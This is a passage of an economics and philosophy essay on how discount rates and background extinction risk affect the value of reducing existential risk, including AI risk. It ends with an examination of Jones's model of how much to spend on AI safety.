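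Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a 250 billion dollar programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. They assumed that Earth would support ten billion people for a million years if no such catastrophe happened, and their most favourable estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad also counts the other ways humanity could die out. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to 50 dollars per year of life, or to 250 dollars if the programme lowers the biological risk only in the current century.

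That is a two-thousandfold increase, but 250 dollars is still far below the tens of thousands that many governments will pay for a year of life. Thorstad compares it with the best global health charities, which he says save a year of life for about 100 dollars. The programme can cost more than 3 million dollars per year of life under the lowest estimates of biological risk. Whether it is cost-effective therefore depends on the size of the biological risk as well as the background risk.

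Thorstad also suggests that people who want to limit the weight of the far future could rely on extinction risk instead of pure time preference. A permanent risk of 20 percent per century does limit it, since M is then about 15 even with δ at zero. But extinction risk can't plausibly replace the higher rates of pure time preference. To match a δ of 1 percent, the probability of extinction would have to be 63 percent in every century, and to match 3 percent, it would have to be 95 percent.

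### Does knowing about the risk weaken the case for reducing it?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how the prospect of extinction affects people's patience. Their model includes a constant yearly risk that an individual dies and a constant yearly risk that everyone does. A selfish person discounts the future at the sum of the two. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore their own mortality, as long as births keep the family the same size. But extinction would kill the descendants too, so the full extinction risk stays in the discount rate.

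Growiec and Prettner derive a paradox from this. People who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, so they are less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest this may help explain why humanity spends so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters.

The effect exists in the model but is probably too small to explain much of what people do. Growiec and Prettner cite discount rates of about 5 percent a year in macroeconomic models, and an average of about 33 percent in experiments with individuals. Adding 0.18 percentage points for extinction hardly changes such rates. If δ is 5 percent, M falls from 1.29 to 1.27. The paradox matters mainly for those who would otherwise discount very little, such as a government that has adopted Stern's rate.

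They also make an exception for interventions believed to lower the risk of extinction. In AI safety, this exception covers the central case. Suppose that AI poses a single danger, during the transition to much more capable systems, and that a programme would remove a tenth of it. If we learn that the danger is 10 percent rather than 1 percent, the programme lowers the risk by a whole percentage point instead of a tenth of one. The future after the transition is as long as before, so the programme is now worth ten times as much. If instead the same danger returns every century and the programme reduces it only once, Thorstad's cancellation applies, and the higher estimate leaves the programme's value roughly unchanged.

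### If the danger passes

Many people who think the current risk is high also think it is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called our era the "time of perils", in which humanity has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Thorstad accepts that a temporary danger would change his conclusion. He considers a programme that lowers this century's risk from 20 percent to 18. If the risk stays at 20 percent in every later century, the programme is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries, the programme is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the programme is again worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

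He illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the remaining days.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous as technology advances. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but so far they have spent little on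 preventing extinction. He adds that future technology will be more powerful than ours, so the reasons for thinking that risk is high today could equally suggest that it will be higher later.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for a single paper. States could use trustworthy AI systems to verify and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction, to detect new pathogens early, and to stop anyone who tries to build a dangerous AI. Such arrangements might last for a very long time, but they might also fail. Each system would need protection against theft and tampering for as long as it existed, and new technology could give destructive power to more people than states could monitor under any treaty.

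*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the value of the future stays small only if humanity has almost no chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero. With a 50 percent chance of reaching a lasting safe state, the expected future is about half as long as it would be if safety were certain, and with a 10 percent chance it is about a tenth as long. If certain safety would mean a future of a million years, a 10 percent chance of it gives an expected future of about a hundred thousand years, compared with about 550 years under a constant risk of one in six per century.

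Another reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's hazard is at least ten times too high. A permanent hazard one-tenth of Stern's, or 0.01 percent a year, gives an M of about 334 when δ is zero. If Stern's estimate and Ng's are equally likely, the average M is about 184.

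The table shows how much this dispute matters at each rate of pure time preference. It uses Ord's one in six as a round figure for a high background risk that the AI programme does not affect. In the futures where the danger passes, only the natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century remains after the first hundred years.

| Extinction risk from other causes | M at δ = 0 | M at 0.1% | M at 1% | M at 3% |
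|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 33.8 | 3.86 | 1.69 |
| One in six per century, forever | 18.8 | 12.3 | 3.35 | 1.63 |
| The same, with a 10 percent chance that it passes after a century | 2,900 | 14.0 | 3.37 | 1.63 |
| The same, with a 50 percent chance | 14,300 | 20.8 | 3.44 | 1.63 |
| One in six this century, then natural risks only | 28,500 | 29.2 | 3.54 | 1.63 |

If δ is 1 or 3 percent, we can leave the question open, because M is almost the same either way. If δ is 0.1 percent, M is between about 12 and 29, and the break-even probability for the $100 billion is between 1 in 410,000 and 1 in 960,000. A small chance of lasting safety barely changes M at this rate, because δ has already reduced the weight of everything after the first few thousand years.

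If δ is zero, the same dispute changes M by a factor of about 1,500. This column applies to anyone who agrees with Stern, whose 0.1 percent was a hazard. His figure gives an M of 34 only if the hazard never ends. If it lasts for a hundred years and only natural risks remain afterwards, M is about 31,000, and the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in a billion.

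## A rate of 1 percent: about four present generations

At a δ of 1 percent a year, the next generation counts for 74 percent as much as ours. People living 100 years from now count for 37 percent as much as people living today, and those living 500 years from now count for 0.7 percent. The whole future is worth about 3.9 present generations.

About 63 percent of that value falls within the next hundred years, so M depends little on the distant future. If we knew that humanity would last only another century, M would still be 2.4.

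Ord notes that the 1 percent rate is a common default among economists, but that does not make it right. A defense of it as pure time preference has to explain why a life should count for less when it comes later. The most promising explanations appeal to the limits of what one generation owes to others and to the special concern people may have for those close to them.

### The argument from excessive sacrifice

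The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, proposed a δ of about 1 percent, "very tentatively". He found it reasonable that morality should treat all generations alike, but rejected a δ of zero because of how much saving it would require. In a simple model where every unit of capital yields the same return forever, a community that does not discount should save a share 1/η of its income. Arrow cited estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two thirds of income. He called this an unacceptable strain on the present generation and concluded that δ must be positive.

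This argument does not single out 1 percent. With a positive δ and a return on capital of α, the best share of income to save in Arrow's model is (1 − δ/α)/η. If the return is 5 percent a year and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1 percent lowers saving from 67 percent of income to 53 percent. Anyone who finds 67 percent unacceptable will probably object to 53 percent too. A δ of 3 percent would lower saving to 27 percent, but so would leaving δ at zero and raising η to 3.75.

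Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, had already objected that the argument misstates what people believe. They believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that later benefits matter less and less. He imagines that, with the same sacrifice, we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to prevent the small one instead, but a discount rate can.

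A limit on sacrifice caps C, the cost in the break-even formula, and leaves V unchanged. The $100 billion in the AI example is about 0.3 percent of annual US output, so it is far smaller than the sacrifices that worried Arrow.

Arrow may have had second thoughts. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) reports that he later seemed ready to agree to a joint paper based on Peter Hammond's case for discounting later generations only by the chance that they never exist. Arrow was to respond with any objections, but he died in 2017, before Hammond had written a draft.

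### Favouring our own

Arrow's lecture also contains a different defence of discounting, based on agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A father, for example, has such a reason to help his own child before a stranger's. Arrow thought that people recognise a duty to treat all generations equally but need not sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each generation may therefore give full weight to its own welfare and less weight to that of later generations, with very distant generations all counting the same.

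Such weights do not fall by a constant percentage a year. Arrow reached a constant rate by treating saving as a game between generations. We can decide how much capital to leave to our children, but they will decide how much of it to consume and how much to pass on, so we take their likely choice into account. Under certain assumptions, successive generations save roughly what they would if everyone discounted at some constant rate.

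That result is about saving and doesn't apply well to extinction. Arrow assumed that investments are short-lived or reversible, so heirs can consume what they inherit, but they can't consume their own existence in the same way. To value preventing extinction, we need the weights themselves. If each of the next 100 generations had half the weight of our own, M would be 51.

In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) responds to the objection that timing is morally neutral by arguing that favouring some people doesn't require thinking less of others. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status or that everyone else should put her first. In the same way, we could be justified in caring more about our children's generation than about people born in 2500 while accepting that the later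 lives are worth just as much.

Mogensen calls this view discounting for kinship. Our children are close to us, our grandchildren a little less so, and each later generation is more distantly related. Kinship here means whatever makes family ties matter, which may or may not be biological. He also considers whether living through the same historical events could create a bond between contemporaries, but thinks it would be too weak to matter much.

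Parfit accepted that common sense lets us favour our children, but denied that this matters when our acts may inflict severe harm. Mogensen disagrees. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would think differently if the one were their own child. The dispute matters more to a government that builds dangerous AI systems than to one that funds research to make other people's systems safer.

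### Does nearness in time matter in itself?

If kinship is what matters, nearness in time is only a proxy for it. Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines someone who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. She can stop a missile that would destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days or one that would destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years, but not both. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the smaller town.

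The example supports a positive rate, but not necessarily one as high as 1 percent. Any δ above about 0.26 percent a year makes the 5,000 count for more. At 1 percent, the later town would need just over 10,000 inhabitants to count equally.

A survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003 gives a number closer to 1 percent. Lloyd reports that the median respondent considered saving 324 lives a century from now as good as saving 100 this year, which works out at 1.2 percent a year. But 64 percent of respondents said that a death next year and a death in 100 years were equally bad. Lloyd answers that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He also repeats Frederick's warning that asking people to make this trade may suggest to them that later lives should count for less.

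Lloyd's explanation of why nearness would create a duty starts from the fact that nobody can change the past. The people in the first town will be able to influence nearly everything that the woman in the bunker can influence now, but the people in the second town will be too late to affect anything that happens in the next seventy years. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events ties people together, somewhat like friendship, and can strengthen what they owe each other.

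In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, SJ Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that merely possible responsibilities can give people alive today stronger duties to one another. If these people had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty to pay them reparations. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that the mere possibility of this shared wrongdoing should strengthen their duties to one another. They accept that working together on a moral project can create such duties. But that claim is narrower, and people can work on the same project across several generations.

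### Fairness between people at different times

Beard and Kaczmarek's argument starts from the same fact about the past. Only people alive now can help people alive now, but people in the future can get help from both us and their own contemporaries. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone they could help, later people would receive more care in total.

Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining disaster. Injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, and some miners in each shaft are still able to help. A narrow tunnel lets people go from A to B but not back. You are in A and can help only one person. All the lives are equally valuable, but only people in A can help the injured in A, while people in either shaft can help the injured in B. Beard and Kaczmarek think you should therefore be more concerned about the people in A.

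The number of possible helpers also matters. In one mine shaft, either of two miners can save a third miner. In another, 100 miners need saving, and each of 200 others can save one of them. If one of the two refuses, the whole burden falls on the other, whereas 100 of the 200 could refuse and the rest could still save everyone. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the duty to help is stronger in the first shaft, which represents the present.

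Beard and Kaczmarek also worry about how much early generations have to do. A sum invested now can grow for centuries, so we can often help later people more efficiently than they can help themselves. In another of their examples, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues. She is in the best position to help them, but it would be unfair to leave all the work to her when people on the surface could come down. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we should bear a cost for later people only if the benefit exceeds it by more than the long-term interest rate.

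This is a reason to leave some problems to later generations, but they could not deal with extinction after it happened. If AI kills everyone in 2035, nobody will be alive in 2100 to help or be helped. In the mining example, it is as if shaft B had no able miners and everyone in it depended on you. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a related question in a footnote, asking what we should do if we knew that future people would not help one another, but they leave the answer to later work.

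They nevertheless think that pure time preference weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with the multipliers, since raising δ from zero to 1 percent cuts M from 33,333 to 3.9 for a future of a million years. Their argument is stronger when they compare preventing extinction with other long-term aims. Discounting removes nearly all the value of making life slightly better 100,000 years from now, but preventing extinction still protects everyone alive today and the next few generations.

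### Partiality does not fall at a constant rate

Even if partiality justifies counting later people for less, it might not justify a discount of 1 percent a year forever. Parfit thought that a discount for kinship should level off. He thought that effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he saw no reason for effects on the fifth generation to concern us more than effects on the sixth. A 1 percent rate reduces the weight by 26 percent between the fifth generation and the sixth, as it does between each generation and the next.

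Mogensen explains that the weight has to stop falling because we owe some concern to every human being, and kinship adds to it. As kinship fades, only the extra concern disappears, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At 1.5 percent a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 of one of us. Accepting that figure would mean valuing one member of one's own group above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls an excessive degree of clan loyalty. He thinks it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At a rate of 1 percent, it falls below that level after about 620 years and reaches 1/22,000 after a thousand.

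Lloyd defends discounting for time itself but agrees that the weight must level off. Otherwise, after some date, saving a billion people would matter less than saving one person today. At 1 percent, that date is less than 2,100 years away.

An example shows how much the levelling off matters. Give the present generation a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the one after that 0.25, and each of the following 100 generations 0.05. The weights are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how partial we may be. They add up to

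1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + (100 × 0.05) = 6.75

compared with 3.9 at a constant 1 percent. The break-even probability for the 100 billion dollars falls from 1 in 127,000 to about 1 in 223,000. Our children and grandchildren count for less in this example than they do at 1 percent, where their weights are 0.74 and 0.55. M is higher because the distant generations keep their 0.05, while a constant 1 percent takes them below that after 300 years.

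No single yearly rate fits these weights. They fall by 2.3 percent a year over each of the first two steps from one generation to the next, by 5.4 percent a year over the third, and not at all after that. A constant rate of 0.53 percent would give the same M but spread the value over the generations quite differently.

The total now depends on the level the weights settle at and on how long humanity lasts. The table keeps the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first three generations and varies the rest.

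| Weight of each later generation | M with 100 later generations (3,000 years) | M with 1,000 (30,000 years) | M with 33,333 (a million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.75 | 51.75 | 1,668 |
| 0.01 | 2.75 | 11.75 | 335 |
| 0.002, or 1/500 | 1.95 | 3.75 | 68 |

At a constant 1 percent, M would be 3.9 in every column. Someone who discounts the near future at that rate but stops once the weight reaches 1/500 gets an M of about 70 if humanity lasts a million years. Partiality therefore restores the dependence on the distant future that 1 percent seemed to remove, along with the dependence on other extinction risks. If those risks come to one in six per century, the illustrative total of 6.75 falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3.35 that a constant 1 percent gives.

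Lloyd and Mogensen disagree about how little a distant life can count. Lloyd compares spending 3,500 dollars to save one life now by preventing malaria with spending it to add 500 future lives in expectation by lowering the risk of an engineered pandemic. The figure of 500 uses the most favourable estimate he cites, ten cents per year of life. If a distant life counts for clearly less than 1/500 of a present one, the malaria charity is the better choice. Lloyd finds a weight that low reasonably plausible, while Mogensen doubts that the weight should ever go below 1/500.

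Economists still have a reason to keep the rate constant, since it keeps plans consistent over time. With the illustrative weights, we would rather give 12 units of welfare to the sixth generation than 10 to the fifth, because both generations have a weight of 0.05. But once the fifth generation is alive, it will give itself a weight of 1 and its children 0.5, so it will prefer its own 10 units and undo our plan. Mogensen does not think this reversal is irrational, because the plans are made by different people with different children, not by one person who may be confused. Lloyd compares it to a man whose first wife is an archaeologist and whose second will be a cancer researcher. His duties change when he remarries, and he may have reason to commit money to his first wife's museum while he still can.

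### From a person to a government

A parent can use their own money to put their own grandchildren first, but a minister may not use public money that way. The government's discount rate also applies to everyone born in a given year, most of whom are unrelated to any particular taxpayer. Kinship gives a childless official no reason to prefer a stranger born in 2050 to one born in 2250.

Mogensen answers by asking what everyone now alive should do together. He imagines two mothers, strangers to each other, who can jointly save two of three drowning people. One child of each mother is among the three, and the third person is unrelated to both. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Likewise, everyone born in the next generation will be a child of people alive today, so humanity as a whole may have reason to put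 that generation ahead of later ones. Mogensen mentions risks from AI among the problems that call for this kind of international cooperation. He leaves open who belongs to this community and how its reasons bind its members.

The kinship argument for discounting suits a treaty better than a national budget. If the United States acts alone, it can favour its own citizens and their descendants. But extinction would also kill everyone else, and kinship gives Americans little reason to care more about foreigners alive in 2050 than about foreigners alive in 2250. Applying a single American rate to all of humanity would discount many people to whom the argument doesn't apply.

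Partiality is also largely a permission. Mogensen argues that we may put our own welfare ahead of our descendants' but do not have to, just as a mother may give up more for her child than the child gains. Among our descendants, we probably have to favour the nearer ones somewhat, though by much less than we are allowed to. Lloyd, by contrast, thinks we must sometimes save the smaller group of people because they are closer to us in time.

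A person who is permitted to discount the future can choose not to, but a government decides for millions of people, some of whom would give up a great deal for posterity and others almost nothing. James Robinson describes an argument that government must respect its citizens' time preferences. The economist Arthur Pigou took the opposite view and wanted the state to protect future people from our irrational discounting. Polls cannot settle this because, as Parfit points out, voters deciding what to support still have to ask whether their community may discount at all.

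Suppose that partiality permits a discount rate of at most 1 percent. A programme that costs 100 billion dollars and lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 passes even at that rate, so citizens could not refuse it on the ground that later people count for less. A programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 500,000 at the same cost fails at 1 percent but passes at 0.1 percent. Citizens could either pay for that one or turn it down without wronging anyone.

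## A rate of 3 percent: less than two present generations

At a δ of 3 percent a year, the next generation counts for 41 percent as much as ours. People living a century from now count for 5 percent as much as people living today, and those living 500 years from now count for about three ten-millionths as much. Half of the value of an endless future falls within the next 23 years, and 95 percent within the next hundred. The multiplier M is 1.7, and it would still be 1.6 if we knew that humanity would last only another century.

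The case for such a steep rate comes mostly from economists. They argue that people show how they weigh the present against the future when they save, borrow and lend, and that a government should weigh the two in the same way on their behalf.

### From market returns to 3 percent

In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) explains how he sets δ in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. He takes the return on capital and the growth of consumption from economic data and uses the Ramsey rule to infer δ. If capital returns 5 percent a year, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 1, δ must be 3 percent. In DICE, δ starts at 3 percent and falls slowly to about 1 percent after 300 years.

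Nordhaus objects to experts who put their own ethics in place of the public's preferences, and he accuses Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". The economist Stephen Marglin stated the principle in 1963, when he called it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens (quoted in Greaves 2017, *Discounting for Public Policy*).

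Nordhaus also judges low rates by their consequences. Suppose scientists discover a climate problem that will cost the world 0.01 percent of its output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's assumptions would justify paying about 7 trillion dollars today to remove it, or 15 percent of a year's world consumption, which he calls completely absurd. He also worries that military planners who discounted so little might start a war today over a possible shift in the balance of power two centuries away.

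The wrinkle example is a fair reason to be wary of a δ of 0.1 percent, but it doesn't justify going as high as 3 percent, since a δ of 1 percent would already cut the payment by about 98 percent.

### The same markets fit a rate near zero

The return on capital and the growth rate determine only the sum of δ and η × growth. Nordhaus points out that a return of 5 percent and growth of 2 percent fit a δ of 3 percent with an η of 1 and a δ of zero with an η of 2.5 equally well. He had originally set η at 1 because the model would not converge on a solution with other forms of the utility function, and the δ of 3 percent followed from that choice.

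With better software, he could try another pair, a δ of 0.1 percent with an η of 2.25. The best carbon price for 2005 was then $19.55 per ton of carbon, close to the $17.12 in his standard version. When he lowered δ to 0.1 percent but kept η at 1, as Stern had, the price rose to $159.

The choice between Nordhaus's two pairs hardly matters for climate policy, because both discount money at nearly the same rate, but it matters a great deal for extinction. When the loss is years of life, the wealth term drops out and only δ remains. M is then 1.7 with one pair and 34 with the other, so the 100 billion dollars breaks even at 1 in 56,000 or at 1 in 1.1 million. We can't use the market data to choose between these figures, because the data fit both pairs.

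More data might help tell δ and η apart. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest choose δ and η together to match evidence on future interest rates and on how uncertain growth is. This is more evidence than a single return and a single growth rate provide. But it is still evidence about how people trade money over time, so applying it to extinction assumes that they would weigh the lives of later generations in the same way.

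### Impatience in experiments

Experimenters measure impatience more directly, by offering people a sum of money today or a larger sum later and varying the later sum to find how much it takes for them to wait. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 such studies. The average was 80 percent a year and the median 37 percent. They found signs that researchers tend to discard estimates of zero or less, which look like mistakes, but keep very high ones that may be just as wrong. Correcting for this lowers the average to 33 percent, and some of their other methods lower it to as little as 15 percent.

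At 33 percent a year, people would value a year of their own life three decades from now at about 1/5,200 of a year today, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people pay into pensions. Macroeconomic models use much lower rates, around 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner take the gap as a sign that the preferences of a whole economy aren't simply the sum of individual preferences.

Matousek and colleagues found higher experimental rates in laboratories than in the field, and higher rates among students than in mixed samples. Rates were also higher for health than for money, perhaps because people can save or borrow money but can't move good health from one year to another. Many experimenters assume that twice the money is worth twice as much to the person who gets it, which biases the estimates if that assumption is wrong.

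The impatience also includes a one-time discount for any delay, on top of the ordinary yearly discount. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that this one-time discount is about 6 percent for money and 25 percent for other rewards. A preference for immediate rewards is no reason to care less about people in 2200 than about people in 2100, since neither group lives now.

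### Whose impatience should count?

People also prefer to have things early because they might die before the later date. If that risk were the same at every age, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, selfish people with an average of 40 years left would face a risk of 2.5 percent a year and behave as if δ were 2.5 percent. That would account for most of a measured rate of 3 percent. Actual death rates are far below 2.5 percent for young adults and far above it in old age, and they can't explain a rate of 33 percent at any age except the very oldest. To the extent that mortality explains impatience, it gives society no reason to discount, because other people will be alive to enjoy the later years.

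If δ were still 3 percent after we removed the effect of mortality, it would describe how people treat their own later years. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, in a 1992 essay that Greaves discusses, distinguish this from discounting the lives of others. A person who takes a short holiday this year over a longer one next year bears the loss, whereas discounting the welfare of people born in 2100 imposes a loss on them without their consent. Greaves adds that if citizens' impatience is irrational, a government may not have to copy it even when it affects only them.

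Market rates are also an odd kind of vote, because people with no savings have little influence on the return to capital and people not yet born have none. Michl, in *Discounting Nordhaus*, draws on the classical theory of growth, in which the owners of capital do the saving, to argue that Nordhaus's method in effect gives the planner the capital owners' preferences. Cowen and Parfit, and later Broome, question the appeal to democracy itself. Someone who publishes an argument for a low rate takes part in a democratic debate, and voters remain free to reject it.

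Market returns matter when a government compares investments. If capital earns 5 percent elsewhere, a project that earns 2 percent may be a poor way to help even future people, who would gain more from the other investment. But this reasoning assumes that people will be alive to receive the returns. A fund set up instead of an AI safety programme can't compensate anyone for extinction, however fast it grows.

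### Rates for money mistaken for rates for welfare

Many of the 3 percent rates in official documents are consumption discount rates, which apply to costs and benefits in dollars, but they are easy to mistake for δ. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which oversees federal cost-benefit analysis, tells agencies to use 3 and 7 percent and gives people's "rate of pure time preference" as one of its reasons. Terminology adds to the confusion, since Nordhaus calls δ "the social discount rate" and Greaves uses the same phrase for the rate on goods.

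Someone who mistook Britain's headline rate of 3 percent for δ, instead of using the 0.5 percent that Freeman and Groom recommend, would get an M of 1.7 instead of 7.2. The break-even for the 100 billion dollars would then be 1 in 56,000 instead of about 1 in 237,000.

### Distant deaths and falling rates

Nordhaus repeats Koopmans's warning not to settle on a discount rate before we know what it implies. Cowen and Parfit had already examined positive rates this way, asking us to imagine learning at 21 that we will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. At a δ of 3 percent, she would have had little reason to refuse it, because the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, 2,000 years later, would have counted for less than a trillionth of one death in her own day.

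Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives deaths from escaped radiation as an example of the harm we might impose on our successors. If a store of nuclear waste is certain to leak in 500 years and kill 3 million people, then at a rate of 3 percent those deaths count for slightly less than one death today.

Cowen has another argument, which Greaves retells using Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and everyone else would fare the same either way, so it seems better that she live later. At 3 percent, though, a life that starts a century later has to contain 20 times as much welfare to count equally.

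A defender of 3 percent can reply that the rate could fall over time. People in many experiments discount less steeply over long delays, and governments have also used falling schedules. Greaves mentions British guidance from 2003 that lowered the consumption discount rate to 1 percent for effects more than 200 years away. Nordhaus's δ also falls. If δ falls linearly from 3 percent to 1 percent over 300 years and then stays there, M is about 1.8, hardly more than at a constant 3 percent.

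A larger decline in δ can change M enormously, depending on when it happens. The table shows M if δ starts at 3 percent and then drops all at once.

| Years at 3 percent | M if δ then drops to 1% | M if it drops to 0.1% | M if it drops to zero and humanity lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 127 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

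So the defender can't use a falling rate both to give real weight to distant deaths and to keep M low, unless humanity's future is short. If δ drops to zero after 100 years, each victim of the radiation leak counts for 5 percent of a person today, which answers much of the objection, but M is then in the thousands. If δ stays at 3 percent for 500 years, M remains at 1.7, but the 3 million deaths together still count for less than one death today.

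### Why M never falls below 1

If we accept a rate of 3 percent or higher anyway, later generations contribute little to the value of preventing extinction, but the present generation contributes as much as before. The table treats several familiar rates as if each were δ.

| δ | Where the figure comes from | Share of the total that lies beyond 30 years | M | Break-even for 100 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
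| 3% | Nordhaus's starting value | 41% | 1.69 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 5% | macroeconomic models | 22% | 1.29 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 7% | highest federal rate for money | 12% | 1.14 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 33% | average in experiments | almost none | 1.00 | 1 in 33,000 |
| without limit | – | none | 1 | 1 in 33,000 |

Raising δ above 3 percent therefore changes the break-even by at most a factor of 1.7, while lowering it to 0.1 percent changes it by a factor of 20.

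The 10 million dollars per life already reflects any impatience people feel about their own later years, so discounting those years at 3 percent would count that impatience twice.

Someone who uses a 3 percent rate and someone who gives later generations no weight therefore disagree about very few programmes. If a programme costs 100 billion dollars, they disagree only if it would lower the risk by between 1 in 56,000 and 1 in 33,000. Anyone who opposes the spending because the future should count for little also has to argue that the programme would lower the risk by less than 1 in 33,000, or that 10 million dollars is too high a value for a life.

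## Jones's model of how much to spend on AI risk

A government can use a break-even probability to decide whether a programme of a given size is worth its cost, but not to decide how large the programme should be. Jones addresses the second question in his 2025 paper on AI's existential risk. He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the disease. Since many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, Jones asks how much it would be worth spending to reduce it.

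### One danger at the end of a decade

Jones imagines a single danger that arrives after T years. If humanity survives it, AI poses no further threat. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety, choosing the spending x that gives the highest value of

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

Here y is income, u is the welfare people get from what they consume, p(x) is the probability of extinction when they spend x, V is the welfare of the years after the danger, and β discounts those years to the present. More spending lowers p but leaves less to consume. At the best amount, the two effects of the last dollar are equal:

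u′(y − x) = −p′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the welfare they gain because that dollar makes extinction less likely. Danial Lashkari's slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, restate the condition in money. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, people should keep spending until one more dollar per person lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million.

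This is the break-even formula applied to the last dollar instead of the whole programme, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose a first 100 billion dollars would lower an immediate risk of extinction by 1 in 20,000 and a second 100 billion would lower it by a further 1 in 60,000, for a total of 1 in 15,000. If only living Americans count, 200 billion dollars breaks even at about 1 in 16,500, so the combined programme passes. But the second 100 billion fails on its own, because it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 33,000 to break even. The best budget is therefore smaller than the largest one that breaks even.

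Jones assumes that some of the risk can't be removed at any price. Each additional year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left, so returns diminish. In his baseline the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and one year's GDP removes half of that half. If people spend n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in percent is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)ⁿ

One year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, and a second lowers it to 0.625.

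In Jones's model, the danger from AI arrives after ten years. Jones values a life at 10 million dollars, or about 180 times the 56,000 dollars that the average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value to 7.5 million dollars. Discounted at 1 percent a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption today.

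With these numbers and no weight on future people, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

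Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly when the risk was low or hard to reduce.

### A mismatch between years and decades

These spending figures are too high under Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's income to each person. But spending 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's income, and it removes only two thirds of that risk. Each person would spend about $88,000 on a risk reduction worth about $23,000 to them.

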